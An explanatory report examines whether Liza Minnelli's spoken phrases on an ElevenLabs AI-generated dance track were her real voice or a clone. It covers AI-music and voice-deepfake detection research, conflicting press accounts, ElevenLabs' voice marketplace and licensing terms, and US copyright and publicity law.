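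At the songs' original volume balance, an ordinary whole-song detector classified 98.7% of the mixes with real vocals and processed accompaniment as fully generated, but only 55.3% of those with processed vocals and real accompaniment. The accompaniment dominated the result, probably because drums and cymbals are strong in the high frequencies the detector uses.

Separating the voice from the music and testing it alone worked badly. After source separation, the detector wrongly flagged 94.7% of the real vocals that had been mixed with processed accompaniment, apparently because the separation software let the decoder marks spread from the accompaniment into the extracted voice. If a detector of this type flagged Minnelli's voice after it was separated from the released song, the result would be very weak evidence.

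Rigaud and colleagues then used the separated stems only to measure how loud the voice was in each frequency band. For every two seconds of audio, they combined those measurements with the detector's score for the full mix, and they trained a small neural network to judge the vocals from both. The false-alarm rate for real vocals over processed accompaniment fell to 26.2%, a large improvement but still more than one real voice in four. That figure may be too low, because the separation software was trained on the same collection of songs.

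Two months later, three researchers at the same company refined the idea in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin, 2026). They mapped the likely AI content of a mix across time and frequency, then compared that map with the places where a particular stem was loudest. A single model worked well on vocals, drums and guitar, including in a second collection of 240 songs. But its estimates hovered around 50% whenever the stem was quiet or silent, and Minnelli's voice is absent from much of her song. The researchers name the quality of source separation as a primary obstacle.

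#### Measuring the share of AI

Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues tried to estimate how much of a mix is AI-generated instead of giving a yes or no. They define the AI share, α, by sound energy:

α = energy of the AI stems ÷ energy of all the stems

The researchers made 21,212 mixes from 240 songs, again using EnCodec as a substitute for a generator, and trained a model to predict α. On songs it had not heard before, its average error was 0.076. That is accurate enough for a rough label such as "about half AI", but it would not help much here. If the voice supplies 10% of the energy in Minnelli's song, α is 0.90 with a real voice and 1.00 with a clone, a gap only slightly larger than the average error. The model also tends to give values between about 0.85 and 0.95 for fully AI mixes, so an estimate of 0.90 would fit both possibilities.

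The ordinary detector separated real from processed drums and guitars fairly clearly, but its scores for real and processed vocals overlapped heavily. The team did not test equalization, compression or the other processing in a professional mix. None of these three studies used stems from a commercial generator. They measured error rates under simpler conditions than those of a released dance track, so the rates for a real voice clone could be higher or lower.

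#### Speech over music

The Deezer and Garcia de la Cruz studies used vocals from ordinary songs, but Minnelli talks. *ToolDF* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included both speech and singing, with music or environmental sounds underneath. It scored detectors by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed fakes and false alarms, counts real and fake clips equally, and has a perfect score of 100. Systems trained on one kind of sound at a time scored about 90 to 98 on speech alone, but only 48 to 56 when voices overlapped with other sounds. Training on mixed examples helped considerably, and the best practical system reached 78.6 on the overlapping clips.

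That best system separated every clip before testing its parts, an approach that had failed in the Deezer study. One likely reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues trained their detectors on separated audio, so the detectors could learn to allow for the distortions. Another is that the scoring was more forgiving, because a clip counted as fake if any part of it was fake. If marks from generated music leaked into a real voice, the system could misjudge the voice and still classify the clip correctly. Minnelli's song counts as fake under that rule even if she recorded every word in a studio, so only a separate verdict on the voice would be useful.

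Detectors can also miss evidence when they work from audio sampled at a low rate. *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that fake-singing detectors working at 44,100 samples a second clearly outperformed those working at the more common 16,000. The lower rate cannot represent anything above 8,000 hertz, where some of the useful traces are.

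#### Whose voice it is

Other software identifies the singer. In *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025), Salvi, Koops and Quinton describe a system they built at Universal Music Group and trained on real recordings from a collection of 134,826 tracks by 2,000 singers. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject equally often, was 4.3% on real commercial tracks from that collection. On 247 real and fake tracks from social media, it was 19.2%, falling to 15.6% after a preliminary filter had removed the cruder fakes.

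The filter rarely rejected real tracks but missed many of the fakes from social media, probably because they were better made. The researchers expected this. They wanted the system to recognize an artist's voice even in a good fake, so that the artist could object to it. A match with Minnelli would make an impersonator unlikely, but a good clone of her voice should match too. The system was trained on singing, so it would be less reliable on a spoken vocal, and the shortage of recent recordings for comparison would reduce its reliability further.

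### Listening

People do not seem much better at this than software. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos in which 97% of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music. The survey covered whole songs, so it does not show how often people fail to recognize a cloned voice, let alone one speaking a few phrases over a beat.

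Listening is more useful for comparing the phrases with one another. A careful listener might notice that the room echo changes between the title and "All eyes on you", or that the voice suddenly sounds decades younger. Someone who knows Minnelli's interviews well might recognize a line. The music hides many of these details, though, and an engineer can disguise others by giving every phrase the same echo and tone. The details would be much easier to hear on the isolated vocal stem.

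### What a test result would mean

The meaning of a test result depends on how likely a clone seemed beforehand. Suppose the chance was 20%, and a detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of real voices. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Minnelli's song.

Out of 1,000 such tracks, 200 would have cloned voices and 800 real ones. The detector would flag 190 of the clones and miss 10. It would also flag 40 of the real voices and clear the other 760. The chances after each result are therefore:

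clone, given a positive result = 190 ÷ (190 + 40) = 83%

clone, given a negative result = 10 ÷ (10 + 760) = 1.3%

A positive result would make a clone likely, but there would still be roughly a one in six chance that the voice was real. A negative result would nearly rule out a clone.

Most of this depends on the 5% false-alarm rate, which the study by Rigaud and colleagues suggests is far too low for a real voice over a generated arrangement. The next table repeats the calculation with the two rates they measured, still assuming that the detector catches 95% of clones, which is probably generous.

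| False-alarm rate | Chance of a clone after a positive result | Chance of a clone after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 83% | 1.3% |
| 26.2% (improved method) | 48% | 1.7% |
| 94.7% (separation, then detection) | 20% | 19% |

A positive result from the improved method raises the chance that the voice is cloned from 20% to about 50%. Simple separation and detection flags real and cloned voices almost equally often, so neither a positive nor a negative result changes the original 20% much.

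Effects can also lower the share of clones that the detector catches. Dance producers freely use echo, compression and equalization, which all change the fine detail that detectors rely on. If the detector caught only 60% of clones and the false-alarm rate was still 5%, the chance of a clone after a negative result would be 9.5% instead of 1.3%.

Loops can also make a detector's result look more certain than it is. Suppose the title occurs five times and a detector flags it each time. If these were five independent recordings of a real voice, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of five false alarms would be about 3 in 10 million. If they were copies of one recording, the detector would mostly repeat the same mistake, and the chance would be closer to 5%. No published account says whether the title on Minnelli's track comes from one take or several. Either way, the song contains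 only a few seconds of different words to test.

### Finding phrases from old recordings

A detector of synthetic speech would not catch phrases cut from old recordings, because a 1975 interview is real speech, just as a 2025 session is. Suppose that before the test the chances were 20% for a clone, 20% for old phrases and 60% for a new recording. With the original 95% and 5% error assumptions, a negative result would change them to 1.3%, 24.7% and 74%. A clone becomes very unlikely, but a new recording is still three times as likely as old phrases.

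The detector might even mistake phrases from an old recording for a clone. If a producer had used source separation to extract Minnelli's voice from a concert, that software might have left artifacts of its own. Rigaud and colleagues note that their separation program uses the same kind of upsampling as the decoders they were trying to detect, although it did not seem to affect the example they examined closely.

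Audio fingerprinting is the right tool for finding old phrases. It is unrelated to ElevenLabs' "sonic fingerprint" and adds nothing to the audio. As Serra and colleagues explain, the software traditionally finds the strongest peaks in a recording, notes their relative positions in time and frequency, and searches a database for the same pattern. Because these peaks stand out from their surroundings, the pattern can survive compression, background noise and equalization. Newer systems use neural networks, some trained to handle changes of pitch or speed as well.

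A search for the source recording works only if the database contains it. A large music database may include Minnelli's albums but not an old television interview or a private tape. Matching is also harder because the phrases are very short and the arrangement adds strong peaks of its own. The search would be more likely to succeed with the isolated vocal and a collection of her interviews and concerts. A close match in timing, pitch and background sound would practically prove that the phrase came from an older recording, but a failed search would rule out only the recordings in the collection.

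## What Minnelli allowed, and why reports about her voice differed

Nobody seems to have published a test of the vocal or a recording of the session, so most of the evidence about Minnelli's voice comes from what she, ElevenLabs and the press wrote. The record looks inconsistent at first. Minnelli welcomed an AI version of her mother's voice in 2024, and in 2025 ElevenLabs put Minnelli's own name on a list of voices that companies could license. Two months later, she wrote that she would not let ElevenLabs clone her.

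### July 2024: Judy Garland's voice

In the summer of 2024 ElevenLabs added the voices of the dead actors Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier to its Reader app, which reads articles, PDFs and books aloud. TechRadar's *How you can get (AI versions of) Judy Garland or Burt Reynolds* quotes a statement in which Minnelli called it "exciting to see our mother's voice available" and predicted that it would "bring new fans to Mama". The same statement appears in Domus' *Eleven Labs AI raises famous voices from the dead* (9 July 2024). A reposted copy of the NBC News story about the album says that ElevenLabs made the deal with the estates "last month", which would be December 2025, about a year and a half too late.

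Minnelli gave narrow permission on behalf of the Garland estate. Users could listen to Garland's voice reading in the app, but according to TechRadar they could not make recordings to share. Domus reported that ElevenLabs also kept the four voices out of its Voice Library, the general collection customers use to generate speech online. Playbill's *Your Next Audio Book Might Be Read by Judy Garland* says the AI Garland would not swear, because the estates had made sure that nobody could use the voices for inappropriate text.

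The statement shows that Minnelli did not object to voice cloning in principle. It may also explain how she came to work with ElevenLabs on a song. Far Out's *Liza Minnelli's first music in 13 years is an AI dance track* relays a Deadline report that the Garland project built trust between her and the company. But the statement is weak evidence of what she would accept for herself, because Garland, who died in 1969, can't record anything new, while Minnelli still could.

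### November 2025: the Iconic Marketplace

ElevenLabs launched the Iconic Marketplace in November 2025. *ElevenLabs' new AI marketplace lets brands use famous voices for ads* (Weatherbed, The Verge, 11 November) lists the 28 launch voices, with Minnelli second, after the actor Michael Caine. Garland was also on the list, so companies could now ask to use her voice commercially, which the 2024 terms had not allowed. It is unclear from these accounts whether Minnelli took part in the decision to offer Garland's voice this way.

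In its announcement, ElevenLabs said that more than 25 voices besides Caine's were "available on the platform today" and gave four examples, including "Liza Minelli" [sic]. The announcement includes a long quotation from Caine but none from Minnelli, and it does not specify what she had agreed to.

The A.V. Club's *Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli give AI company greenlight* was more definite, stating in the rest of its headline that the two let the company "clone their voices". It also noted that only four of the 28 people were alive: Caine, Minnelli, Art Garfunkel and the Olympic triple jumper Al Joyner. Those four could give permission themselves, while heirs or other rights holders had to decide for the rest.

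How much this tells us about Minnelli depends on whether ElevenLabs used "available" to mean that it had already built a clone of each voice, or only that clients could ask for one.

The A.V. Club describes a process that supports the second meaning. A company requests a voice, ElevenLabs contacts the rights holder and draws up a licence, and it replicates the voice only after that, by cloning it or synthesizing it from archive material. If so, ElevenLabs might not have had a clone of Minnelli's voice at the launch. But The A.V. Club was partly summarizing The Verge, where Weatherbed wrote that some of the voices "have been achieved" with cloning and others from archival audio, which suggests that ElevenLabs had already made them.

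ElevenLabs had made an AI version of Caine, which spoke in a demonstration on the company's website, according to The A.V. Club. None of these reports mentions a similar demonstration by an AI version of Minnelli. With instant cloning, ElevenLabs would not have needed to prepare a clone of her voice in advance.

The launch list is a reason not to read too much into the word "available". The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* says that ElevenLabs recreated its historical voices, including Mark Twain's, from archival recordings. No recording of Twain is known to survive, so either ElevenLabs based his voice on something else, or "available" did not always mean that a faithful copy existed.

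The rules for using a voice are clearer. Rights holders had to approve any commercial use in advance, according to The Decoder. In its current marketplace guide, *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, ElevenLabs tells applicants to describe their project's format, purpose and audience. The performer or rights holder then accepts or rejects the request, and a licence sets out the permitted uses, territories and dates. ElevenLabs warns that a request may fail because of the project's content, its fit with the performer's brand or the performer's availability.

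The listing suggests that Minnelli, or someone acting for her, was willing to consider offers. It did not give every client permission to use her voice, and it does not show that she approved a clone for "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This". But these rules were written for outside clients, and ElevenLabs could have made a separate agreement with her for its own promotional album. Neither side has published one.

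Performers and estates can also allow some uses and forbid others. *Celia Cruz's voice is entering the AI era* (Gardinet, 2026) reports that the Cuban singer's estate lets ElevenLabs use her voice for speech but not for new music, although Cruz is on the marketplace. "We're not creating new songs or trying to reinvent Celia," the estate said. Minnelli could have accepted a similar arrangement, such as considering narration requests but keeping AI vocals off her records, but no published document shows that she did.

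### 21 January 2026: the Facebook post

Minnelli posted her denial on Facebook the day the album came out. In the text Coleman quoted for Entertainment Weekly, she praised ElevenLabs as a "Six Billion Dollar techno behemoth" that "does amazing things", but said she would not allow "this great company" to "[c]reate, clone or copy my voice!" "We used AI arrangements," she wrote of the song, "Not AI vocals", and "The shout outs are all mine!"

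Minnelli says that she spoke the words in the song and that AI did not generate them. eWeek reported that her representative said the same.

The refusal is harder to interpret, because she may have meant this song or any use of her voice. In Coleman's text, the sentence about cloning ends before the words "On this dance track", so on its own it isn't limited to this song. "Will not allow" also sounds like a standing rule. But she uses the whole post to announce the song and answer its critics, and she does not mention the marketplace. Someone rejecting a rumour about one recording could easily write this way without thinking about an advertising licence from two months before.

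Minnelli also said less than some reports attributed to her. The Daily Beast wrote that she claimed no AI was used "to enhance or replicate" her vocals. In the quoted post, she ruled out replication but did not mention enhancement, such as AI noise removal.

On the same day, ElevenLabs was promoting voice licensing to the album's contributors. It said in its press release that several of them "will also join" the marketplace, but on its website that several "are on" it. Both could be partly right, since Minnelli and Garfunkel had been on the launch list and Michael Feinstein appeared only later. Neither text names the artists, so we can't tell whether ElevenLabs still counted Minnelli among them in January.

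### November 2026: missing from the marketplace

Minnelli was no longer listed on the ElevenLabs marketplace page by 24 November 2026. A copy saved that day lists 39 voices, including Garland, Garfunkel and Feinstein. ElevenLabs gives no reason on the page for Minnelli's absence.

Minnelli left at some point in the year after the launch, but exactly when and why is unknown, and neither she nor ElevenLabs seems to have announced it. The obvious guess is that she withdrew because of the views in her Facebook post. If she left before 21 January, the post may have described a decision she had already made. If she left afterwards, she may have asked ElevenLabs to update the list to match the post.

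But Minnelli was not the only person to disappear. Comparing the stored page with the launch list that Weatherbed published shows that 13 of the original 28 have gone:

- **Athletes:** Shoeless Joe Jackson, Babe Ruth, Ty Cobb, Jack Dempsey, Rocky Marciano, Al Joyner, Johnny Weissmuller and Jim Thorpe
- **Others:** Liza Minnelli, Burt Reynolds, Amelia Earhart, Mark Twain and Alan Turing

All eight athletes on the launch list are now gone from it, probably for a shared reason, such as the end of an agreement with an agency or a decision by ElevenLabs to concentrate on entertainers. Their departure does not explain Minnelli's, but it shows that names left the list for reasons unrelated to her post. Her licence could have expired, she could have changed representatives, or ElevenLabs could have removed her because few clients asked for her.

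Minnelli does not appear to have publicly broken with ElevenLabs. The company's page for the music project still listed her as one of the album's artists in June 2026, although that listing does not depend on any licence for her voice.

### Whether the listing contradicts the post

The table shows how the answer depends on the meaning of the listing and the scope of her refusal.

| | "Available" meant that clients could ask | "Available" meant that ElevenLabs had a clone |
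|---|---|---|
| **She refused a clone on this song** | No conflict | No conflict, though a clone existed before the song came out |
| **She refused any clone of her voice** | The listing invited requests that she would now reject | Conflict, unless she had changed her mind or had not approved the clone |

Only one of the four combinations is a direct contradiction, and it has innocent explanations. Performers often leave licensing to agents, so Minnelli may not have followed what ElevenLabs was offering in her name. She may also have agreed in November and changed her mind by January.

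The listing is weak evidence that the song used a clone of Minnelli's voice. If ElevenLabs had a clone, someone working on the song could have used it. But the song needed only a few spoken phrases, which Minnelli could have recorded in minutes, and using a clone would have made her statement on release day false. ElevenLabs sells voice clones, so it also had a commercial reason to advertise an authorized AI performance by Minnelli if it had one, yet neither its press release nor its announcement described her vocal that way.

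### What the reports said

Journalists gave very different accounts of the voice. BroadwayWorld called the vocals "authentic", while Effingham Radio, a local radio website, said the album used "synthetic vocals styled after well-known performers". DNA Magazine's *The Internet Asked If Liza Minnelli's New EDM Track Was A Deepfake* took Minnelli's side but said she sings on the track, when she only speaks.

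| Report | Date | What it said about the voice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BroadwayWorld | 21 January 2026 | "Authentic vocals by Minnelli" over generated arrangements | No source given |
| Mashable | Launch day, from its wording | "An AI Liza Minnelli" in the headline; her part in the production "not clear" in the text | ElevenLabs' press release, blog post and spokesperson |
| Consequence | Undated, around the launch | Unclear whether human, machine-assisted or fully generated | Billboard's description of the whole album |
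| eWeek | 22 January 2026 | Her actual voice | Her representative, through another outlet |
| Coleman, Entertainment Weekly | 22 January 2026 | AI "apparently" did not supply the vocals | Her Facebook post |
| The Daily Beast | Undated, after her post | Minnelli "claims" that AI did not enhance or replicate her vocals | Her post |
| DNA Magazine | Launch week | "Really her singing" | Apparently her denial |
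| Far Out | Undated, after her post | A track "made entirely by AI", with spoken declarations by Minnelli | Her post, her press statement and Deadline |
| Amante, Il Sole 24 Ore | Undated, after the launch | Synthetic voices on a "clone album" | Listening and inference |
| Effingham Radio | Undated, after the launch | Synthetic vocals modelled on Minnelli and others | An unquoted statement attributed to ElevenLabs |

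The reports' sources matter more than the number of reports on each side. Those that accept the voice as real mostly rely on Minnelli or her representative, so they repeat a single account. BroadwayWorld may be an exception. Its contrast between real vocals and artificial arrangements closely matches the one in Minnelli's post, so it may have come from there, but the site could also have asked a publicist.

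The reports of a synthetic voice have weaker support, since none of them cites anyone who saw a clone being made or used. The vocal could resemble old interview clips, as Amante heard, without being synthetic. The article also says that the artists own their tracks and receive all the streaming revenue, which it says "confirms" that the "entries" were synthesized with their approval. "Entries" is probably a machine translation of the Italian *voci*, which can also mean "voices". Either way, the conclusion does not follow, because an artist can own a recording whether or not the voice on it is real. Amante also names the rapper Denzel Curry as a contributor, although he is not on ElevenLabs' list.

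The Effingham Radio account is the least reliable of the ten. It says that ElevenLabs wanted to demonstrate "expressive singing voices" based on broad stylistic cues, not direct imitation. In its press release, however, ElevenLabs said that named artists had each produced a track with its music model. Minnelli and Garfunkel, the two performers Effingham Radio mentions, both speak on their tracks.

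### Why the reports disagreed

Much of the confusion began with ElevenLabs' press release, in which the company said that each track "blends their signature sound with the capabilities of Eleven Music". Minnelli's statement there mentions "using my voice and new tools", and Garfunkel's refers to "my voice plus the technology". All three descriptions fit either a studio recording or an approved voice clone. In the same release, ElevenLabs invites companies to license an artist's "voice, style, or musical identity" through the marketplace, so a reader could reasonably connect the tracks with voice licensing.

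Minnelli complained that a few trolls "didn't bother to read the truth", but the release did not include it. ElevenLabs never explained how her vocal was made. One sentence saying that she had recorded it herself would have prevented most of the argument.

Some writers also described the album as a whole, so readers could easily assume that the description applied to every song. Weatherbed called it an album of AI-generated songs in *ElevenLabs made an AI album to plug its music generator*, and NBC News called it an "AI-generated album" in its headline. These are fair descriptions of a project built around a music generator, but they do not distinguish a generated arrangement from a generated voice. Billboard distinguished the tracks with imitated voices from the rest, but Consequence, which relayed Billboard's report, said it could not tell which kind Minnelli's was.

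ElevenLabs' reputation for synthetic voices made a clone seem likely. The reposted NBC News story calls it "an AI voice-cloning company". Mashable noted that Minnelli had recently joined a marketplace for cloned celebrity voices. This was relevant, but under a headline about "An AI Liza Minnelli", readers could take it as an explanation of how the song was made. The article never says that her vocal was a clone. According to DNA Magazine, the connection with ElevenLabs started the deepfake rumours.

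Timing probably explains part of the difference too. Mashable wrote that ElevenLabs had announced the album "today" and did not mention Minnelli's Facebook post from the same day, so the article may have come first. Consequence does not mention the post either, and its subheading says the album "will be available" on Spotify, which suggests that its report was also early. Minnelli was already answering critics on release day, so people had started to argue about the voice before her denial reached most of them.

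Far Out quoted the denial but still called the song "a dance track made entirely by AI", so timing can't explain its wording. Two sentences later, it says Minnelli provides the spoken declarations. The writer may have meant only the music, or may have used "made by AI" loosely for any song that depends on a generator. A reader who saw only the opening would misunderstand what Minnelli had said.

Coleman took more care, attributing the claim to Minnelli and asking ElevenLabs and her representative for comment. Neither had replied when the article appeared on the evening of 22 January.

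None of the disputed reports seems to have been corrected. The articles by Far Out, Consequence and Amante have no correction notice, and neither does a repost of the Mashable article dated 22 January. A repost might not include later changes, so Mashable may have amended its original.

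## Who owns the song and who is paid

In a statement for the album's launch, Minnelli said that her parents had made "wonderful dreams that were owned by other people", while ElevenLabs "makes it possible for anyone to be a creator and owner". Her parents, Judy Garland and Vincente Minnelli, made many of their best-known films at MGM, and the studio owned those films. In its press release, ElevenLabs promised the album's artists full ownership of their work, release through their own streaming channels and all the streaming revenue.

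ElevenLabs can promise in a contract not to claim Minnelli's track, but a contract settles ownership only between the people who sign it. Copyright also binds everyone else, and in the United States it requires a human author. Because AI generated the arrangement, Minnelli may have no copyright in it, even if ElevenLabs gives her every right it has. MGM's contracts, by contrast, gave the studio films that copyright clearly protected.

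### What ElevenLabs' terms gave its users

ElevenLabs (2026) updated its general terms of service on 12 February, three weeks after the album came out. Under these terms, users keep all rights in what they upload and what the software generates, but only "as between you and ElevenLabs". ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), dated 9 October, apply the same rule to music. Sophia Noel, of the company's partnerships team, told NBC News in January that "if you create music, you own that entirely." Her statement fairly summarizes ElevenLabs' position, but it does not describe copyright law.

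Under the February terms, users also give ElevenLabs a permanent, irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use their uploads and results to run and improve its services and develop new products. The licence covers any voice in the uploads, although ElevenLabs promises not to commercialize a voice on its own without permission, and users can opt out of future training. ElevenLabs (2026) kept the licence when it revised the terms in October. If Minnelli's team had uploaded her vocal under these terms, she would have owned the recording but could not have withdrawn the licence. If they added her voice in other software, the licence would cover only the arrangement.

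The arrangement might not be unique either. ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2025), dated 4 August, warns that the model may give other users similar or identical music, and that no user has rights in another user's result.

A user's subscription determines whether they may release the music. ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025) applied in January 2026 to customers who had enrolled since 21 November. The table compares them with the October 2026 terms.

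| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming, Free and Starter plans | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Streaming, Creator to Business plans | Allowed | Allowed |
| Streaming, Enterprise plans | Terms on request | Allowed |
| Credit to ElevenLabs | Required on all six standard plans | Required only on the Free plan |
| CDs and vinyl | Not allowed on any standard plan | Allowed on paid plans |
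| Playing the music in public | Only on the Scale and Business plans | Allowed on paid plans |

If Minnelli's team used an older Enterprise account, the rules were stricter. Before 21 November, ElevenLabs (2025) barred Enterprise customers from putting generated music on Spotify, Apple Music and similar platforms.

Under the standard January rules, Minnelli's team could have released the song on Spotify with a Creator or Pro plan, but the ban on "public playback" would presumably have kept the dance single out of nightclubs. The August 2025 terms also barred users from selling or distributing generated music "on a standalone basis", and Minnelli's press release offered the song for sale in digital music shops. A track with her voice on it is probably not "standalone" output, but ElevenLabs did not define the phrase.

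The album's artists probably had separate agreements with ElevenLabs. The company headlined its press release "Inks Deal with Industry Heavyweights" and promised "full authorship and commercial rights", more than any standard plan offered that month. ElevenLabs has not published the agreements, so it is unknown whether they removed the permanent licence or let the company use the songs in its own advertising.

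### Copyright in each layer

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that existing law protects a human author's original expression, even in a work that also contains AI output. It does not protect material that is purely AI-generated or over which a person had too little control. The Office also concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control. It judges other human contributions case by case, and courts can disagree with it.

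A recorded song normally contains two copyrighted works. The composition is the words and music, and the sound recording is a particular performance and production of them.

Copyright probably doesn't protect the words of "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This". Copyright Office regulations exclude titles and short phrases, and the song's reported words consist only of these. Unlike Minnelli, whose spoken phrases have no melody, Emily Falvey wrote a melody and lyrics over her AI-generated backing and should have copyright in both.

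Minnelli's performance is the best-protected part of the song, if she recorded it as she says. Copyright in a sound recording covers the captured sound of her delivery, including its timing and emphasis, even when anyone can use the words. She might share that copyright with a producer who shaped the recording. If a producer took the phrases from an old interview, a broadcaster or record company might own that recording.

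A voice clone would make the performance harder, though not necessarily impossible, to protect by copyright. In a blog post, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) treats Randy Travis's "Where That Came From" as a good example of AI assisting a human author. Travis, a country singer, has limited speech after a stroke, so James Dupré sang the song and software converted Dupré's voice into a clone of Travis's. People therefore controlled the melody and phrasing. The National Law Review explains that copyright can protect an author's expression when AI adapts it, but not expression that AI generates. If someone had typed Minnelli's phrases into a text-to-speech clone, the model would have determined much of the delivery.

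Of the song's layers, the arrangement has the weakest claim to copyright. If someone wrote a prompt and used the result unchanged, the Copyright Office would treat the music as unprotected. A plan that sets the style and duration of every section is more detailed, but it still consists of instructions. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, the Office's view is that prompts convey ideas, which copyright does not protect. If a musician had written a melody and fed it into the model, the musician would keep copyright in whatever part of it was still audible in the result.

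If someone cut up the generated music, rearranged its sections, added a part played by a musician or built effects around Minnelli's phrases, copyright could cover those choices, but not the generated sounds themselves. Choosing the best of several finished results, as Michael Feinstein seemed to describe, is probably not enough by itself for copyright protection.

#### The court cases

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, as Bomboy reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The appeals court's decision therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not ruled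 on the issue, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case*. Under that decision, Eleven Music cannot be the legal author of Minnelli's arrangement, but the decision does not rule out authorship by a person who directed the model.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to Minnelli's situation. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, and the Copyright Office refused to register it, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. Allen compares the generator to a camera and relies on an 1884 Supreme Court decision that a photograph can have an author.

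The comparison is partly fair, since a photographer does not draw the picture either, but a photographer can see the scene, choose the angle and arrange the light, while someone who repeats the same music prompt can get a different melody each time. On 16 January 2026, five days before the album came out, the government filed the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which included its own motion for judgment without a trial. The case was still pending on 7 July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and there seems to have been no ruling since.

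A win for Allen would not automatically help Minnelli. If prompting can make someone an author, the author of her arrangement is whoever wrote the prompts. If that was not Minnelli, she would normally need a signed transfer to own the copyright, unless the music counted as a work made for hire. A looser standard for authorship could therefore give someone else a claim to the arrangement, which probably belongs to nobody now.

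### What a copyist could take

The table shows roughly what US law would let others do without permission if Minnelli recorded the vocal and AI generated the entire arrangement, with no human edits.

| Use | Copyright | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading the whole song | Infringes the vocal recording | The platform's own rules |
| Sampling Minnelli speaking the title | Probably infringes the vocal recording | Publicity rights, especially in advertising |
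| Looping a passage without her voice | Allowed | The streaming service's terms |
| Recreating the beat and chords | Allowed | None obvious |
| Speaking the same phrases over another track | Allowed | A false suggestion that Minnelli took part |
| Making a clone of her voice say something new | No copyright in a voice itself | Publicity and voice-clone laws |

The third row is surprising because a producer who loops eight bars of an ordinary dance record usually needs permission from the owners of both the recording and the composition. Here the producer might not need permission from either. Minnelli's contract with ElevenLabs would not help her, because the producer never signed it.

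Extracting the music from under her voice would be riskier, because source separation might leave a trace of her protected performance. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether copying a tiny fragment of a recording can infringe its copyright, so even a faint trace could be a legal risk.

A cautious producer would probably avoid reusing any of the track, since a musician may have played or rewritten part of the arrangement and a listener can't reliably tell which bars are free to use.

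A copyright registration could remove some of that doubt. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim, unless the amount is trivial. It says it has registered more than a thousand works on this basis. An application for Minnelli's song might claim the vocal performance and the editing but exclude the generated music. The owner of an American work generally can't sue for infringement until the Office has registered the work or refused to register it. Press reports do not mention a registration for this song.

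### Rights in Minnelli's voice

Copyright protects a recording of Minnelli's voice, but not the sound of her voice in general. State law covers the voice itself through the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled for the singer Bette Midler after an advertising agency hired a soundalike for a car commercial. The agency's permission to use the song did not allow it to imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell cars.

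Newer state laws deal with AI directly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice against unauthorized simulation as well as unauthorized use of real recordings. In California, since January 2025, a contract clause that lets a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person can be unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. New York has a similar law. Terms.Law's *What ElevenLabs's Terms Actually Say* counts voice-cloning consent laws in at least 12 states. These laws vary, and which one applies may depend on where the performer lives and where the use takes place.

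There does not seem to be a general federal law of this kind. The Copyright Office recommended one in July 2024 to cover realistic but false digital replicas (Price, 2025, *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*).

These laws give some force to Minnelli's statement that she would not let ElevenLabs clone her voice, but she can also choose to license it. If she or her agent signed a licence for the Iconic Marketplace, its wording would matter more than her Facebook statement. Publicity rights are also separate from ownership of the song, so someone who lawfully copied the generated arrangement would still need Minnelli's permission to use a clone of her voice on it commercially.

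### The music used to train the model

ElevenLabs calls Eleven Music's output "rights-cleared", and Noel told NBC News that the company had "fully trained" its music model on licensed music. If so, ElevenLabs differs from developers that trained on recordings without permission. We can't tell from these statements whose music ElevenLabs used to train the version behind Minnelli's song.

ElevenLabs' announcement of the album mentions deals with Kobalt, a music publisher, and Merlin, which negotiates digital licences for independent labels and distributors. But Billboard reported in August 2025 that ElevenLabs meant to use music from those two deals to train a later model, Eleven Music Pro. It had also signed deals with Landr, a production and distribution platform, and SourceAudio, which hosts millions of songs for licensing, including production music for film and advertising. Mati Staniszewski,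 ElevenLabs' chief executive, mentioned other partners without naming them.

The arrangement probably came from the original model, so Kobalt's songwriters and Merlin's artists may have contributed nothing to it. The training music may have come largely from production libraries, but ElevenLabs has not published a list.

For the later model, songwriters and artists had to opt in. At first, they were eligible only if Kobalt and Merlin's members controlled all of the rights in both the composition and the recording. Kobalt's deal was worldwide and lasted two years. Participants were to receive a share of a royalty pool according to how many of their works ElevenLabs used for training, with more weight for popular works. Billboard could not find out exactly how Kobalt measured popularity. In simplified form:

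share = (number of works × popularity weight) ÷ weighted total for all works

In a hypothetical example, if the pool were $100,000 and the model had trained on 10,000 works, a songwriter with 20 works of average popularity would receive $200. If each of those 20 works had a weight of 3 and every other work had a weight of 1, the songwriter's share would be 60 ÷ (9,980 + 60), or about 0.6%, which comes to about $598.

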